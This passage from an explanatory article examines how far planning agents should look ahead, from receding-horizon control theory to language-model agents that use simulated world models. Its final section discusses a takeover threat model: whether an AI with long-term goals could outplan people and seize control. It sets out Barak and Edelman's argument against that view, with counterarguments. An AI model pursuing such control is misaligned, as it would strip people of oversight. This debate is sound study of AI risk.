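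A search can also go wrong when the model and the evaluations are exact, as the averaging result shows. The RockSample test also used an exact simulator, but the program was limited by the number of futures it could sample.

Shortening the search helps against model error, but it can make an agent depend more on a bad value estimate. A designer can find out which error matters by replacing the learned model with an exact one and changing nothing else. Hamrick and colleagues did this with Minipacman agents in mazes the agents had never seen. Rewards began to fall beyond 125 simulations per move with the learned model and at 3,125 with the exact simulator, so model error explained the early decline but not the later one.

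A warehouse has no exact simulator of its customers, but the designer of its ordering program can run the program on past months, using recorded demand in place of forecasts. If the program still places worse orders when it plans further ahead, the problem is probably its value estimate, which a better demand forecast won't fix.

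## How much of a plan to carry out before planning again

An agent that plans 50 steps ahead can have a commitment length of one, carrying out only the first step before it observes and plans again. This exposes it to much less error than carrying out the whole plan. In the earlier example with a growth factor of 1.1, the simulated state could be 11.6 away from the real one after 50 steps, but only 0.01 away after one. Replanning at every step lets the agent choose each action for the state it is actually in, whereas an agent that carries out the whole plan may take its last actions in a state very different from the one it planned them for.

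Errors in the distant part of the simulation can still affect the first action, and they matter more when the best first action depends strongly on distant events. Control theorists have worked out how strong this dependence is for several kinds of system.

### Receding-horizon control

Engineers call this method receding-horizon control, or model predictive control, because the end of the plan moves one step further away each time the agent replans. The agent repeats four steps:

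1. It observes the current state.
2. It uses its model to find the best sequence of actions for the next k steps, often with a value estimate for everything after that.
3. It carries out the first action.
4. It discards the rest of the plan and starts again.

Suppose the warehouse's target is 50 units in stock at the end of each day, and orders arrive the same day. As before, the model predicts sales of 20 a day, but customers buy 15. The program always plans five days ahead, and each surplus unit costs 10 cents a night.

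| Days between plans | Daily orders | Closing stock | Cost of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | $2.50 |
| 2 | 20, 20, 10, 20, 10 | 55, 60, 55, 60, 55 | $3.50 |
| 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | $7.50 |

Daily replanning stops the error from building up, but it doesn't correct the model, so the warehouse still has 5 units too many every night. To remove that surplus, the program has to use its sales records to lower its demand forecast.

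An agent that replans daily may still need to look several days ahead. In the first section's example, delivery took two days, so the agent had to simulate three days to see any benefit from ordering, even if it would carry out only the first day's order.

### What exact forecasts are worth

*The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studies a controller that has an exact model of everything in its system except disturbances, such as unexpected demand. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus the disturbance. The cost of each step depends on the squares of the state and the action. The controller has exact forecasts of the next k disturbances, and its regret is its total cost minus that of a controller with exact forecasts of all the disturbances from the start.

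Over T steps, the regret of receding-horizon control is at most a constant times

λ^(2k)·T + 1

Here λ is a number below 1 that is smaller when the controlled system recovers faster from a disturbance. The loss from a limited window therefore shrinks exponentially as the window grows. A window proportional to log T is enough to keep the total regret below a constant, however long the task. This holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, and for some systems no other method can achieve it with a substantially shorter window.

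The formulas are easy to work out for a system with a single state variable x, such as the gap between actual and target stock. Suppose the next state is x + u + w, where u is the action and w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1, and each step costs x² + u². The best action is then

u = −0.618·(x + w_0 + 0.382·w_1 + 0.146·w_2 + …)

where w_0 is the disturbance about to happen and w_1 is the one after it. Each further disturbance has only 38% as much influence on the action as the one before.

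| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step | Extra cost compared with knowing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 262% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.472 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.451 | 1% |
| All | 0.447 | 0% |

The useful window is longer when actions are heavily penalized, because the controller has to start adjusting early to avoid sudden corrections. If the penalty at each step is x² + 100u², each disturbance further ahead has about 90% as much influence as the one before it. Avoiding 99% of the loss from having no forecasts then requires knowing 24 disturbances in advance, compared with three in the first case.

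### When the forecasts are wrong

Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, bound the regret when forecasts of disturbances contain errors. One part of the bound shrinks exponentially as the window grows. The other increases with the forecast errors inside the window, but gives exponentially less weight to errors in more distant forecasts. They recommend a long window when disturbances are large and roughly predictable, and a short one when disturbances are mild and forecasts are poor.

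In the one-variable system, leaving out the forecast for a given step adds a loss proportional to the variance of the disturbance. Using the forecast at face value adds the same multiple of its mean squared error, provided that errors at different lead times are independent. For a controller that takes forecasts at face value, the best window therefore ends exactly where they stop being more accurate than the base rate. As before, a controller that shrinks its forecasts correctly needs no cut-off.

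Making the window too long may do little harm or a lot, depending on the system. Suppose the forecast for five steps ahead has a mean squared error of 4, four times the variance of the disturbance. In the system with lightly penalized actions, using that forecast adds 0.0002 to a minimum loss of 0.447 per step. In the system with heavily penalized actions, it adds 1.1 to a minimum of about 5. Poor long-range forecasts therefore do the most harm in slow systems, which also need good ones most.

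Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, extend the theory to controllers whose model of the system itself is wrong. Their bound multiplies the squared errors of forecasts τ steps ahead by λ^τ, where λ is again below 1. If λ is 0.8 and the squared error grows by less than 25% per step, each more distant forecast adds less to the bound. If the squared error grows faster than that, each adds more, so a long window makes the guarantee worse.

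The conditions are stricter when the model is wrong. Errors in forecasts of disturbances can be any size, but errors in the model of how actions change the state must be small, because a controller with a bad enough model can't keep the system stable. For nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions, the controller also has to aim for an end state close to the best possible path, and it usually doesn't know that path. Lin and colleagues say their bound doesn't guarantee that the controller will find a plan within those limits. They also give an example with simple inventory dynamics in which the influence of distant events may not fade exponentially. A real warehouse, which can't order a negative quantity or sell stock it doesn't have, may therefore need a longer window than the linear theory suggests.

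### When changing plans is expensive

Frequent replanning can be wasteful if every change of plan costs money. *Smoothed Online Combinatorial Optimization Using Imperfect Predictions* (2022) proposes choosing a planning window whose total forecast uncertainty roughly equals the cost of switching to a different decision. Suppose the warehouse pays $500 to change delivery companies, and the expected loss from forecast error is $10 on the first day, $20 on the second, and so on. The total reaches about $500 after nine or ten days, so each plan should cover roughly that period. If switching cost $50, each plan should cover only about three days.

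An agent can also combine plans made at different times. In averaging fixed horizon control, several copies of a planner start on different days, and each carries out its whole plan before replanning. The agent takes the average of the actions they recommend. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (Chen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) proves that with a realistic model of random forecast errors, this method can perform well with a window of constant size, however long the task. Against an adversary, the window would have to grow without limit.

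Chen, Comden and colleagues compare averaging several plans with receding-horizon control in *Using Predictions in Online Optimization*. Averaging helps most when the plans contain different mistakes. If five plans have independent errors of equal size, the error in their average is about 45% as large as a single plan's. If all five overestimate demand because they use the same faulty forecast, averaging them doesn't help.

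### Replanning with a learned model

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested receding-horizon control with learned models of simulated robots. To control a two-legged walker, the agent planned 50 steps (half a second) ahead and replanned at every step. Its average reward was 869 with one type of learned model, 750 with another, and 921 with the exact simulator.

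When the agents replanned less often on the walker task, and on one where the robot catches a ball in a cup, the reward fell sharply with the probabilistic model trained on single steps, but not with the deterministic model trained to predict several steps in a row. On two other tasks, the models performed similarly. A designer can therefore sometimes make it safe to follow a plan for longer by improving how the model learns.

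Some of the drop may occur because an agent that replans less often also considers fewer possible action sequences, and so may do worse even with an exact model.

Frequent replanning didn't help with a humanoid robot. The planner repeatedly found action sequences that the learned model predicted would let the robot float in mid-air. Each new plan starts from the robot's observed state, but the planner can still exploit the same flaw in the model.

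### Full plans and single steps in language model agents

Language model agents often have a commitment length of one. They call a tool, such as a database search, read the result and then choose the next call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with writing the complete list of calls in advance and replanning only if a call failed. Both kinds of agent had the same tools and examples and were tested on about 3,000 questions that required looking up and combining facts.

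They tested four models on five sets of questions. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods were within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. The table shows one typical result and two exceptions. Input tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads.

| Questions and model | Accuracy with a full plan | Accuracy one call at a time | Input tokens with a full plan | Input tokens one call at a time |
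|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

The step-by-step agents read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the agents with a full plan, because they reread the instructions and tool descriptions before every call. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer tokens with a full plan, but the other three models wrote more.

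Gemini did badly when planning one step at a time, partly because it got stuck repeating calls. On GrailQA, it repeated an identical call in 29% of questions, compared with 2% when it used full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan makes the model more likely to change its strategy instead of trying the same call again. Step-by-step planning had no consistent advantage on more complicated questions or with less forgiving tools.

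Full plans worked well here partly because failures were easy to detect. A call counted as a failure if it returned no valid result. If a call returns a plausible but wrong answer, an agent that replans only after failures will continue with its plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and think step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

### Committing to guesses about the unseen

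In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents had to plan without seeing the whole environment. In one of the two tasks, the agent had to collect a coin in a nine-room building. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they had observed. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed. Some bold agents also received statistics about the buildings. For example, room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

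The table covers agents that wrote their own plans. Its figures are averages over three models and 100 buildings, calculated from published results for routes of different lengths.

| Agent | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Nearly all these agents found the coin, so they differed mainly in how many calls they used. Without statistics, bold planning saved few calls and caused many failures, but with statistics it saved about 40% of the calls. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the experiment can't show how much of that saving came from the information and how much from carrying out more of each plan before planning again.

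Huang and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a formal description of the building and passed it to a conventional planning program. These agents often described likely connections as certain. Gemini sometimes put a likely connection back into the description after observing that it wasn't there. This is risky in a long plan. If three connections each exist 83% of the time and are independent, all three exist only 57% of the time. The experiment's statistics were exactly right for the set of buildings, so the study doesn't measure how badly the agents would do with wrong statistics.

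Agents that started boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures often struck a reasonable balance between failures and calls. When they wrote their own plans, they had fewer failures than the bold agents and needed nearly as few calls.

### Replanning on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest shop and its opening hours. The agent wrote a list of subgoals, tried to achieve each one by clicking and typing, and could revise the list once if it failed.

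Replanning made the agents' lists of steps less like those written by people. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 61% to 56% for plans in ordinary language, and from 68% to 59% for plans in a formal planning language. But the agents completed more of their subgoals and more tasks overall. When they replanned, they had already seen the websites, so they could choose steps that were possible there. Some of the lost similarity may be harmless, since an agent that replans partway through a task can leave out steps it has already completed.

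Better plans wouldn't have fixed most of the failures. When the researchers gave GPT-5-nano subgoals based on human annotations, it still succeeded on only 36% of tasks. About a third of its actions didn't change the page. The measured improvement also depends partly on a language model's judgment of whether the agent had completed each subgoal.

### When replanning is not enough

Replanning works best when the agent can easily correct a mistake. The coin experiment gives a rough idea of how easy the correction has to be. With statistics, the bold agents saved 1.8 model calls per task but made 1.5 more failed attempts. Bold planning was therefore worthwhile only if a failure did less harm than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, the limit was about 0.2 calls. Huang and colleagues recommend caution for tasks where failures are expensive or irreversible, such as automating a laboratory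 procedure, though they haven't tested this advice.

Frequent replanning doesn't shorten the commitment when an action can't be undone. A warehouse that buys six months' supply of a snack is committed for six months, even if its program replans every morning. If customers stop buying the snack, the next plan can only limit the loss. The agent has to account for uncertainty about the whole period before ordering, or start with a smaller order if the supplier allows it.

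Observing can also be expensive. In the numerical example above, the average surplus grows with the time between plans. If the warehouse replans every m days and each stock count costs K dollars, the surplus and the counts together cost an average of

0.25·(m + 1) + K/m

dollars a day. This is lowest when m = 2√K. The warehouse should therefore count its stock every two days if a count costs $1 and every 20 days if it costs $100. In an unstable system, where errors grow exponentially, the agent can't wait much longer even when observations are expensive.

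Slow feedback causes a different problem, because the agent may replan before it sees the results of its last action. Suppose the warehouse is 20 units short and deliveries take ten days. If the program counts only the stock on the shelves, it will order another 20 units every morning and have 200 on the way before the first delivery arrives. Replanning less often would reduce the over-ordering, but it is better to include inbound orders in the state, as Alibaba's program does.

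## Simulated futures in language model agents

A language model can serve as a world model wherever text can describe the environment. Given the current situation and a proposed action, it predicts what the agent would see next. If the warehouse program is considering asking its supplier for early delivery, the model might predict that the supplier will agree but charge an extra $50. If the program adds this predicted reply to the text and proposes another action, the model's next prediction becomes the second step of a rollout. These predictions concern the results of the agent's own actions, whereas Bosse and colleagues asked language models questions about politics and business.

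An agent can read a simulated future before it acts. It can also simulate one risky action and take it only if the predicted result is good, or pass the simulation to a search program that compares many possible futures. How much the predictions help depends on how the agent uses them and how accurate they are.

### A peak at three steps

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how far ahead such an agent should simulate. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as finding an object, heating it in the microwave and putting it somewhere else. A job takes about eight steps on average. One copy of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight language model, chose the actions, and another copy, trained on records of the game, was the world model. Before each real action, the agent proposed an action and the world model predicted the result,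 and they repeated this for k steps. The agent then read the simulated future and chose its real action.

The researchers measured accuracy by breaking the predicted and real descriptions into simple facts and comparing them. The predicted facts became less accurate with each further step. The agent's success rate rose until k reached three and then fell, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between foresight and accuracy.

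Falling accuracy may be only part of the explanation. A longer simulated future also gives the agent more text to read, and it contains more of the agent's own proposed actions, which may be poor even if the world model predicts their results correctly. The optimizer's curse is probably not a cause, because the agent simulates a single future and doesn't pick the best-looking of several.

Simulation helped overall. Without further training, an agent that simulated succeeded on 41% of tasks, compared with 19% for an agent that reasoned before each action but didn't simulate. Much of that gain may have come from the extra computation. An agent that used a similar amount to propose several actions and select one succeeded on 36%, only about seven fewer of the 140 test tasks. When the researchers also trained the agents, the simulating agent's lead over this one was larger, at 89% compared with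 78%.

### How the agent learns its depth

Liu and colleagues' agent varies its planning depth. In the version without training, the language model reads the task and the current situation and picks a depth between 0 and 5. In the trained version, a small extra layer in the network makes this choice.

Training starts from recorded expert solutions, which show the right actions but not the right depths. At each recorded step, the researchers gave the agent simulated futures of different lengths and measured how likely it then was to choose the expert's action. They labelled the step with the k that gave the highest value of

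log(probability of the expert's action) − λk

where λ is a charge for each simulated step. Later in training λ is 0.2. With that value here, one more simulated step is worthwhile only if it makes the expert's action at least 22% more likely. Suppose the probability is 40% with no simulation, 60% with one step, 70% with two and 72% with three. The scores are −0.92, −0.71, −0.76 and −0.93, so the label is one step.

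The simulated futures used for these labels follow the expert's own actions, so they may reveal the answer the agent is supposed to work out.

The agent then learns to imitate the expert's actions and the labelled depths, and finally practises in the game. During practice, its reward is the game's reward minus 0.2 for each simulated step and 0.01 for each real one. Practice greatly improved the success rate, which was only 71% without it.

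The trained agent did better than agents with a fixed depth. It used only about a fifth of the extra text needed to simulate five steps before every action. It also did better than an agent that chose its depth at random, while using less text, so the benefit didn't come just from varying the depth.

The penalty for simulating is the same whether or not the world model's predictions are reliable. It is also high, since simulating three steps before each of eight actions would incur a total penalty of 4.8, while no single action can earn more than 1. Even an agent with a perfect world model would therefore have good reason to simulate rarely.

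The agent has no direct measure of prediction error, such as the disagreement between several models or the learned error that AdaMVE uses. It can learn about errors only indirectly. If long simulations mislead it in a certain kind of situation, it will fail more often there and may learn to simulate less. If the world model became less reliable after training, the agent could not detect this and shorten its simulations.

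Liu and colleagues also found that the agent simulated further in environments with longer tasks, which they see as adaptation to complexity. Their limits could explain part of this, because they allowed up to eight steps in science tasks but only five in household tasks.

Simulation also takes time. The trained agent's median time per decision was 14 seconds, and its median time for simulation alone was about 8 seconds.

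### How long simulated text stays accurate

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can simulate whole tasks. They trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment. They had seven agents complete tasks entirely inside the simulated world, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment.

The table shows results for a world model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the success rate of the same agents working in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the two success rates were equal, so planning in the simulation did not reduce success.

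| Environment | Next descriptions predicted exactly | Replayed success as a share of normal success |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

This test is demanding because the agent commits to a plan for the whole task before seeing any real results. The agent did well in text adventures despite many inexact predictions, partly because the same situation can be described in several ways and only one counted as correct. It did worst in web shopping because the world model had to make up the search results.

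Many of the shopping errors must have been harmless too. Shopping tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests take about 11 steps on average. If each prediction is right 79% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 are right about 8% of the time. If every wrong prediction had ruined the plan, the ratio would have been closer to 0.08 than to 0.67.

A small amount of real information removed most of the remaining loss. When Li and colleagues started the shopping simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. So an agent may be able to plan much further ahead if it first observes the part that is hardest to predict. For example, the warehouse program could retrieve the supplier's current price list and then simulate the rest of the order.

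The household and science figures are probably too optimistic for an agent that has to plan with only the information it has. In those two environments, the world model received a full description of the starting state, including details hidden from the agent. An agent in a real kitchen can't see what is in a closed drawer until it opens the drawer.

A world model's accuracy also depends on which agent is acting and, as with simulated robots, it is least reliable for behaviour unlike anything in its training data. GPT-4o had produced the training episodes, and simulations were less reliable for weaker agents that behaved differently. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio in one set of science tests was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the training episodes with episodes from three other agents, none of which was GPT-4o-mini.

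Simulating even one step can be useful before an action that can't be undone. In the shopping environment, buying an item ends the task. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first and buy only if the world model predicted success. The next table shows their published results, averaged over the seven agents.

| Maximum number of checks | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% |
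| 4 | 34.3% |
| 10 | 34.3% |
| 50 | 33.7% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first two checks. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the text the agent has read, which changes its behaviour. More checks also give a bad purchase more chances to pass by mistake.

Errors can build up within a single description as well as from one step to the next. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so a mistake early in a description can affect everything after it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) proposes using models that can fill in the words of a description in any order. If the arrival date at the end of a delivery record is already fixed, such a model can use it to fill in the earlier fields.

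Before any special training, a model of this kind predicted text closest to the real results on three of four test sets, by one standard measure of similarity. An ordinary language model did best on the fourth, which involved database queries. Text similarity doesn't measure whether errors grow more slowly over a long rollout.

### Predicting several actions at once

An agent also needs to work out what it will do later. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on partly completed tasks, asking each for the next one, two or three actions. All 12 were correct less often as the number of actions rose, as judged by a language model.

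Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking three actions ahead makes the first action worse, and the first action is the only one that has to be right for an agent that replans after every action.

Sun and colleagues also asked for complete plans. The gap between complete plans and next actions was much smaller for the strongest models.

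| Model | Correct next actions | Correct complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 20% |

The two columns come from different sets of tasks, but a comparison of both kinds of planning on the same 300 tasks showed a similar gap. So a horizon too long for GPT-4o may be reasonable for a stronger model.

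Adding irrelevant tools to the list of available ones lowered the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct by 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for its next actions. A model that writes a whole plan at once has many chances to pick a wrong tool and sees no results that could help it correct the mistake.

In two environments where agents could carry out their plans, writing a complete plan first worked better than acting directly in five of six comparisons. Results improved in all six when Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan and the agent revised it before acting. The critic was stronger than the agents and apparently had reference information that it was told not to reveal, so agents that check their own plans may gain less. The comparison still suggests that an imperfect long plan can be worth making if a critic catches its mistakes.

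### When an exact simulator doesn't help

If inaccurate predictions were the only problem, an agent with an exact simulator should do better than one without. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), using nine models that can read both text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through realistic 3D scenes, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles. They could try an action in a copy of the environment before taking it, so the predictions were always correct.

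Only two of the nine agents did better with the simulator, by 1 and 2 percentage points. One did equally well, and the other six did worse by 4 to 8 points. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
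| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |

Some gains were larger than the averages. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. But average success fell on all four tasks when the agents had to simulate before every action.

Qian and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how the agents used the predictions. Some agents repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the results. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results.

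The design of the test may account for some of the losses. In the published procedure, simulated and real actions count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates a lot may run out of actions before it finishes. This would be worst for agents that must simulate every time. Qian and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less when they called the simulator more often, but agents probably make more calls on tasks they find difficult.

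The study is good evidence that accurate predictions aren't enough, but it provides little evidence about how far ahead an agent should plan. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, each simulated action starts from the agent's real current state, so the agent sees only one step ahead. An exact ten-step rollout might have been more useful, or it might have given the agents even more to misinterpret.

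### What a short lookahead can miss

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language model agents usually look ahead too little. They say an agent that reasons step by step tends to choose the action that looks best now, and then can't recover when that action turns out badly.

They prove that any limited lookahead can be costly in the worst case. Suppose a task consists of several stages, and at the start of each the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. Both are followed by k steps with no reward. On the next step, the good action pays R and the bad one pays nothing. An agent that simulates only k steps sees no difference between them, so if it has even a slight preference for the bad action, it will choose that every time. Over a task of H steps, it loses at least

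R·⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In a task of 100 steps, the agent misses 49 rewards if it looks one step ahead, 24 if it looks three steps ahead and 9 if it looks nine steps ahead.

The proof assumes that the simulation is exact and that the agent assigns no value to anything beyond step k. An agent with a decent value estimate would know which action leads to the reward, even with a short lookahead. The example is also deliberately hard for the agent, since every reward arrives one step after its lookahead ends.

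The same example shows why an unreliable long rollout can be better than a reliable short one. Suppose each reward arrives on the tenth step and each simulated step is right 90% of the time, so all ten are right only 35% of the time. If the agent's choice is no better than a coin flip whenever the rollout goes wrong, it still picks the good action 67% of the time, while an agent that looks nine steps ahead always picks the bad one. But if the model's errors consistently make the bad action look better, the agent picks the good action only when the whole rollout is right, or 35% of the time, so the longer rollout has a much smaller advantage.

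Wang and colleagues tested lookahead on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Their method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate routes that are three steps long by default. A language model scores each route as a whole, and the search uses those scores to evaluate the possible first steps. The agent then takes one step and searches again.

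The next table gives results for one set of questions, averaged over four language models and two ways of building the agent.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pick the step that looks best now | 59.8% |
| Keep several promising routes, judged step by step | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 71.8% |

Wang and colleagues also built traps, first steps that looked attractive but led away from the answer. Agents that judged one step at a time fell for 56% of them, compared with 18% for FLARE. The rate rose to 72% when agents kept several routes, because the program still judged each route by how attractive its steps looked.

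Lookahead helped FLARE but mostly didn't help the agents in Qian and colleagues' tests, even though the simulated results were exact in both. The most likely reason is that FLARE uses a search program to decide what to simulate, compare the futures and carry the result back to the first choice. The language models in Qian and colleagues' tests had to do all of this themselves.

FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 61.3% for an agent that reasoned one step at a time. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without any search, so training can sometimes replace explicit lookahead.

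### Learning foresight from real results

A language model often simulates without a separate world model, by predicting the effects of each action in its reasoning. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the compounding error in these predictions "simulation drift" and try to reduce it by training the model on futures that really happened.

They used two games. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears at random after each move. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The training has two stages:

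1. A search program tries out many sequences of moves in the real game, including ones that end badly. A language model reads the results and chooses a move. The researchers then condense its analysis into a short explanation of what each option would lead to, and train the agent to write such explanations itself.
2. The agent plays the game and learns from rewards. To judge a position, the program plays many random games from it and averages the scores.

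Random play is a poor guide to how a good player would do, but it is fast. In 2048, the program could play over 1,000 random sequences in under three seconds, while the language model needed three to six seconds for a single move. The random sequences also follow the game's real rules, so they contain no model error.

The agent was a model with only 4 billion parameters. The table compares it with two much larger ones.

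| Agent | Score in 2048 | Boxes placed per Sokoban level |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 721 | 0.39 |
| After the first stage | 3,335 | 0.72 |
| After both stages | 4,504 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4,040 | 1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 1.06 |

The trained model slightly outscored GPT-5 in 2048 but placed only half as many boxes as GPT-5 in Sokoban. Its final Sokoban score overstates how well it handles new levels, because it practised on the levels used for that score in the second stage. On a smaller 2048 grid it had never seen, it scored 464, up from 187 before training but well below GPT-5's 1,184.

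The results show that a small model can learn to play much better without searching before each move. It is less clear that the model learned to predict further ahead. The training examples also contained good moves found using the search, so the agent may have improved partly by copying them. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues would need to compare the agent's written predictions with what happens in the game one, two and three moves later.

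### Why three steps is not a constant

The best depth in Liu and colleagues' household tasks was three steps, but a designer shouldn't use that number for other agents. Even in the same game, a different world model could have stayed accurate for much longer. Li and colleagues' model predicted 99.9% of ALFWorld's next descriptions exactly. If it stayed that accurate throughout a rollout, the chance of at least one error would take over 500 steps to reach 50%. The same calculation gives about 49 steps for their science tasks and three for web shopping. Real rollouts will do worse because errors make later predictions harder, but the differences between environments are very large.

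The two ALFWorld models differed mainly in their inputs and training data. Li and colleagues' model received the full starting state and everything that had happened since, and it was trained on 40,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues' model received little more than the current description and the proposed action, and it was trained on about 3,100 expert episodes from the game plus the agent's own attempts. An agent whose simulations go wrong after three steps may therefore need a better record of what it has already seen rather than a shorter planning horizon.

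The agent's ability also matters. Liu and colleagues' agents had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest agents in the other tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. Stronger models may predict more accurately and use their simulations better, and both would tend to lengthen the best planning horizon. They may also need less simulation if they already choose well without it.

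A designer can find the best planning depth for a particular agent by measuring its success rate at each value of k. In a text game, the designer can then repeat the test with exact futures, as Hamrick and colleagues did with Minipacman. If success now keeps rising beyond three steps, a more accurate world model should let the agent plan further ahead. If it still peaks at three, the designer should change how the agent uses its simulations, for example by having a search program compare several futures.

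## What limited foresight means for AI systems with long-term goals

Some researchers worry that an AI system with goals of its own could plan years ahead, outmanoeuvre people and take control from them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that such a system may gain little from planning that far ahead if nobody can forecast years ahead.

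They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people at many kinds of work, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that it would have much advantage over people assisted by short-horizon AI. In their terms, designing a bridge or writing software is a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits. A long-term goal requires planning on the scale of taking over the world.

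The argument depends on four premises:

1. Far enough ahead, a more intelligent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. An AI would need forecasts that far ahead to benefit from having long-term goals.
3. People can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals, whose work they can check.
4. Training an AI on short tasks doesn't normally give it long-term goals.

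### Does intelligence stop helping far ahead?

Barak and Edelman expect forecasts of most large systems to behave like weather forecasts, which are no better than the base rate after a few weeks. The mathematics of unstable systems supports this view, because in such systems even a much more accurate model can predict only a little further ahead.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army intelligence tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large firms 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions depend less on this kind of ability, but the inference is weak. As a commenter on the essay pointed out on the online forum LessWrong, if a job also requires other qualities, selecting people for those will lower the average score even if intelligence is useful at every level.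 Executives' scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at large ones. And data on people can't show how useful an ability far beyond the human range would be.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos erases information in systems that settle into a stable range of states, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that a simple baseline captures the predictable growth and the rest is noise. But a baseline for the whole economy doesn't determine which firm gets the growth. Suppose two firms of equal size can forecast only a month ahead, but one makes better decisions and grows 1% more each month. After ten years of monthly replanning, it will be about 3.3 times as large as the other. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human executive with the same short-horizon AI would make equally good monthly decisions.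 The dispute then depends on how well people can use such systems.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's ability still matters a lot for forecasting weeks ahead and for making plans of several steps. Sun and colleagues found that the strongest models outperformed the others by much more on complete plans than on next actions, and Bosse and colleagues found that a stronger model was better at forecasting events up to ten weeks away. These results don't show what happens over years, where Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to disappear.

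### Strategies that need little foresight

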